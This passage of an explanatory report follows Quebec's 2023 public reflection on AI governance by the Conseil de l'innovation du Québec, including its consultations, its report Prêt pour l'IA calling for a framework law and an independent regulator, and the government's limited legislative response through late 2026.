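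This gave the Council people who knew the subject well, but some of them had a stake in the answers. The clearest case is public investment, where the co-leads were the heads of the research fund, an innovation cluster and a research consortium. They could judge better than most whether Quebec was spending its AI money well, but they were unlikely to conclude that it should spend less. Quirion was also one of the Council's founding members.

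### The planned phases and the deadline

On 4 May the Council announced that the reflection would have three phases. The co-leads would first consult experts from a range of fields. Representatives of civil society would then take part through public forums, and the last phase would be a published report with recommendations to the government.

The June booklet has a more detailed plan. The experts on each theme would identify the main issues and offer preliminary recommendations at a first workshop. The Council and the co-leads would check these ideas against existing research and in interviews of 30 to 90 minutes, and the Council would write a summary of the current situation. The experts would then meet again to correct factual errors, fill gaps, discuss disagreements and consider how the recommendations would work in practice. Finally, each group would choose its preferred measures and,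 where possible, separate urgent ones from those that could wait.

The Council also added a public questionnaire, which the April and May releases had not mentioned, to reach people with practical experience, local knowledge or an informed opinion. It still planned more than one forum to discuss preliminary results before the final report.

According to the April release, the Council "could" submit its recommendations in autumn 2023. Within a week, on 4 May, the Council committed to submitting them by the end of autumn, and it repeated that date in June. This gave it less than eight months from the announcement to cover six themes. In October it wrote that it expected to submit the recommendations by the end of the year, about ten days later than it had promised. Poitras still gave that date to the Commons committee on 12 December.

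## What the council delivered and what the government did with it

The Council gave the ministry its final report, *Prêt pour l'IA*, in January 2024, a few weeks after the promised end of autumn, and released it on 5 February. Its main advice was that Quebec should pass a law on AI. Nearly three years and two changes of premier later, no government appears to have tabled one.

### What the Council did between May and November 2023

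The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec had involved more than 200 experts when it published a preliminary activity report in October 2023. By the end of the reflection, it had involved nearly 250, in more than 25 meetings and workshops held from May to October. More than twelve ministries attended a workshop, and seven of them gave the Council a list of their reports or projects on AI.

The Council published five of the planned papers on the current situation. Two dealt with public investment, one in research and the other in the private sector, but none covered work and employment or Quebec's international role. The lack of a paper on work is surprising because job losses had been one of the opposition's main worries in June. Some co-leads wrote detailed reports of their own, which may have partly made up for the missing papers.

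The public call for contributions ran from 8 June to 14 July. According to the final activity report of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the web page received more than 6,300 visits, and 422 people or organisations sent complete and valid answers. Respondents chose whether to take part, so their answers aren't a reliable measure of what Quebecers in general thought. But the Council had asked for practical experience and informed opinions, and 422 contributions are a useful number for that purpose. It published an analysis of the answers and the full text of those from respondents who agreed to publication.

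The Council had announced several public forums and held one, on 2 November 2023 at the Centre Mont-Royal in Montreal. The host opened it by reading a fable written by ChatGPT, in which a fox opposes rules for technology and an owl argues for caution. Experts then presented the findings and preliminary recommendations on each theme and took questions. People could also comment in an online chat or on a digital wall. Poitras, the privacy commissioner, told the Commons committee that the forum aimed to test the preliminary findings and get feedback, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

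It is unclear how many people took part in the forum. In the summary of its activity report, the Council wrote that the forum brought together more than 1,500 people, but later in the report it wrote that nearly 1,500 had registered, of whom about 250 were in the room. The second account is more precise and probably more accurate, but it leaves open how many of the other 1,250 or so watched online, since people often register for free events and don't attend.

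### Criticism of the forum and the choice of experts

In a 2024 article in the magazine *Policy Options*, Lahcen Fatah complained that the forum had left little room for debate. He also thought that the experts lacked diversity and that the Council had not made clear how it selected them.

The forum's format supports his first complaint. The experts had one day to cover six themes, and most registrants could take part only by typing. The public could still have had some influence, because the Council and the co-leads held their last working session on the recommendations in late November.

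The Council's activity report describes how participants were chosen, though it was not written as a reply to Fatah. The Council and the co-leads invited people for their technical or social expertise on AI, and wanted a range of workplaces, disciplines and professions. The participants came from industry, the civil service and non-profit organisations, and the Council published their names.

This is a sensible way to choose experts, but it only partly answers the criticism. The Council did not explain in its activity report how it chose between candidates, and a range of professions is a limited kind of diversity. A workshop can include a lawyer, an engineer and an economist but nobody who has lost a benefit because of an automated decision. The Council could have found such people through the public call, but they would have filled in a questionnaire rather than discussed the recommendations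 with the experts.

### The case for a framework law

In *Prêt pour l'IA*, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec made 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. The first was that Quebec should start work without delay on a framework law (*loi-cadre*) for the responsible development and deployment of AI. *Ready for AI* (2024), a summary by the Canadian law firm BLG, presented the whole document as a call for legislation.

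The Council gave three main reasons for a law. Existing law has gaps and is sometimes hard to apply to AI. The hands-off approach of recent years had already done harm, through disinformation, discrimination and surveillance, and more powerful systems could make this worse. Clear rules would help companies, which need to know their legal position before they invest in AI, and would give the public more reason to trust the technology. Fitzgibbon had made a similar point about trust in April 2023, but not as an argument for a law.

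The law would set out guiding principles, such as those of the Montreal Declaration, and apply to both public bodies and private firms. Its obligations would depend on the severity of the risk, and it would protect people where a system could seriously affect their rights. The Council suggested, for example, that people have a right to be told explicitly when they are dealing with an AI system while receiving a service. That would go well beyond the existing duty to give notice of fully automated decisions, because a company would also have to tell customers when a chatbot was answering their questions about, say, a refund policy.

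The Council did not draft a bill, and its executive summary has no list of uses to ban, although in a framing note it had asked the governance group which uses Quebec should prohibit. A framework law leaves much of this to later regulations, so it can keep up with the technology more easily, but its strength depends on who writes those regulations.

The Council's second recommendation, almost as important as the first, called for an authority independent of the executive to enforce the law and to recommend and develop its regulations. The Council named two models: the Autorité des marchés financiers, which regulates Quebec's financial sector, and the Office des professions, which oversees the professional orders. The authority would coordinate with existing regulators and run a permanent forum that included civil society. The Council itself advised a minister responsible for economic growth,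 and it did not propose that he or any other minister police AI.

The Council also wanted citizens, workers and professionals to help shape the law through a rigorous democratic process. The government had turned down a parliamentary inquiry in June 2023. The Council's advice implied that its own consultation had not been enough.

In a briefing that March, Obvia (2024), the observatory led by Lyse Langlois, one of the co-leads, said Quebec's framework would have to take account of standards adopted elsewhere if the province was to stay attractive and competitive. This is a reason to design the law carefully but a weak argument against having one, since companies that sell abroad have to follow foreign rules anyway.

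### The other recommendations

The Council's third priority was a rapid review of labour law and social policy to protect workers from losing jobs to technology and from being managed by algorithms. It also asked the government to update teaching about AI from kindergarten to university.

Much of the rest would cost money. The Council recommended a programme to train AI trainers, significant investment in research, more support for firms that make tools to test or certify AI, and more computing power, including a Quebec branch of an international "CERN of AI". It also wanted a bank of cultural data in French and Indigenous languages, following Sweden's example, because the AI systems Quebecers use are trained on too little French-language or Quebec material. An "AI for Quebec" programme would fund strategic projects in public services such as health and education. Six of the twelve priorities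 involve new programmes, funding or support, and another is a national strategy for sharing data.

The Council argued that researchers had the means to tackle only a fraction of the problems AI was creating, and it singled out the social sciences, AI safety and effects on society as areas for investment. Some co-leads ran organisations that could benefit from this spending. That does not make the advice wrong, but the call for a law deserves more weight than the call for more research money because it offered the Council's partners less obvious gain.

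The Council had also come to take risks from advanced AI more seriously than in June. *Prêt pour l'IA* mentions a second appeal, from October 2023, in which experts, again including Bengio, asked governments to act quickly to contain the risks. A box in the report uses King Midas to illustrate alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. But the proposed law was mainly about harm to people's rights, and the Council treated safety largely as a subject for research.

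For the government's own use of AI, the Council recommended a public register of the systems in use. It pointed out that the existing rules for public administration predated generative AI. It also wanted every AI system in the administration, including those that only communicate with the public, to undergo a risk assessment like the one federal institutions must carry out for automated decisions. The last of the twelve priorities was to set up, within three months, a transitional steering committee that would draw up an action plan and a timetable. It is unclear whether the government ever created the committee.

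### A partial response from the government

The Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), a large union federation, broadly welcomed the recommendations on the day they were published and agreed with Fitzgibbon that Quebec needed governance based on trust. It wanted a framework law as soon as possible, with unions and the workers they represent central to drafting it and applying it in workplaces, and was concerned that the government might write the law without them. The Council had a union leader among its co-leads and had proposed a forum on AI for employers and unions, so its position was fairly close to the CSN's.

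The government first acted on its own use of AI. Later in February 2024, Caire's ministry required public bodies to declare every system, project or other initiative that used AI, and to follow any guidance it issued on the subject. The government presented this as a response to the recommendation for a public register. A register does require such an inventory, but the declarations go to the ministry. Until the government publishes the information, patients cannot use it to find out whether a hospital uses AI to set priorities on a waiting list.

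The government's key measures for 2024–2026 were also part of its existing strategy for AI in public administration, so they did not fill the gap in the rules for private companies.

No framework law on AI seems to appear in the Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Bills Introduced in the National Assembly* for the session from November 2022 to September 2025, or in its list for the next session, which ended in April 2026. Premier François Legault resigned that month and Christine Fréchette replaced him. A third session opened on 5 May (Assemblée nationale du Québec, 2026), which left little time to pass a law of this size before the October election. Any unfinished bill lapsed when the Assembly was dissolved.

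Quebec did legislate on some narrower problems the Council had raised. The Council had urged the government to use every means it had, including legislation, to make French-language and Indigenous works easier to find on large platforms. It noted that 70% of what Netflix subscribers watch starts with a personalised recommendation. On 11 December 2025, members debated and voted on the adoption of Bill 109, on the discoverability of French-language cultural content (Assemblée nationale du Québec, *Débats de l'Assemblée nationale*, 2025). That bill became law, as did Bill 24, which protects consumers against misleading or fraudulent use of a person's identity or image. Bill 24 could help against some AI-generated fakes, though its title does not mention AI.

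Politicians remained most willing to discuss AI's potential harms when it came to culture. On 18 February 2026, the Assemblée nationale du Québec unanimously adopted a motion recognising that generative AI directly threatens artists' work and economic stability. The motion creates no rights for artists. In a report published by the Gouvernement du Québec, an advisory committee made thirty recommendations to the culture minister and argued that cultural sovereignty in the age of AI should guide future policy.

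These measures fall short of the general rules the Council wanted. For instance, neither Bill 109 nor Bill 24 would require an employer to tell job applicants that an AI system had ranked them. After the federal Bill C-27 failed in January 2025, Quebec could no longer count on Ottawa to fill part of this gap.

### Who is in charge in late 2026

The Council had promised to follow up on its recommendations. According to Obvia's *Action IA*, in June 2024 it was a partner in an industry day at Ubisoft's research laboratory in Montreal, where nearly a hundred people from companies, universities and public organisations discussed the responsible use of AI. The event was closer to the Council's usual work of helping firms adopt technology than to preparing a law.

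Sirois is still chief innovator. In 106.9 Mauricie's *La culture d'innovation, c'est d'avoir le goût de se dépasser* (2026), a radio interview broadcast on 1 December, he talked about robots and automation as ways to raise productivity, exports and employment. The interview followed his tour of firms in three regions of eastern Quebec.

The ministers have all changed. The Parti Québécois, which supports independence for Quebec, took power after the election of 5 October 2026, with Paul St-Pierre Plamondon as premier. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Conseil des ministres* lists Stéphane Paquet as minister of economic development, innovation and energy, essentially Fitzgibbon's old portfolio. The justice minister, Marie-Claude Sarrazin, is responsible for privacy law.

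Quebec also now has a minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, Anne Nguyen. None of the ministers involved in 2023 had AI in their title. According to CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026), the premier had praised Nguyen's expertise in AI during the campaign, and he appointed her on 21 October, soon after she first won a seat. *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that the government began to dismantle the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Affairs less than two weeks later. Public bodies had been required to declare their AI systems to that ministry.

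Nguyen's appointment gives the framework law a more obvious sponsor than it had under Fitzgibbon, but the new government has had almost no time to table a bill. The Assemblée nationale du Québec scheduled the new legislature's first sitting for 1 December 2026.
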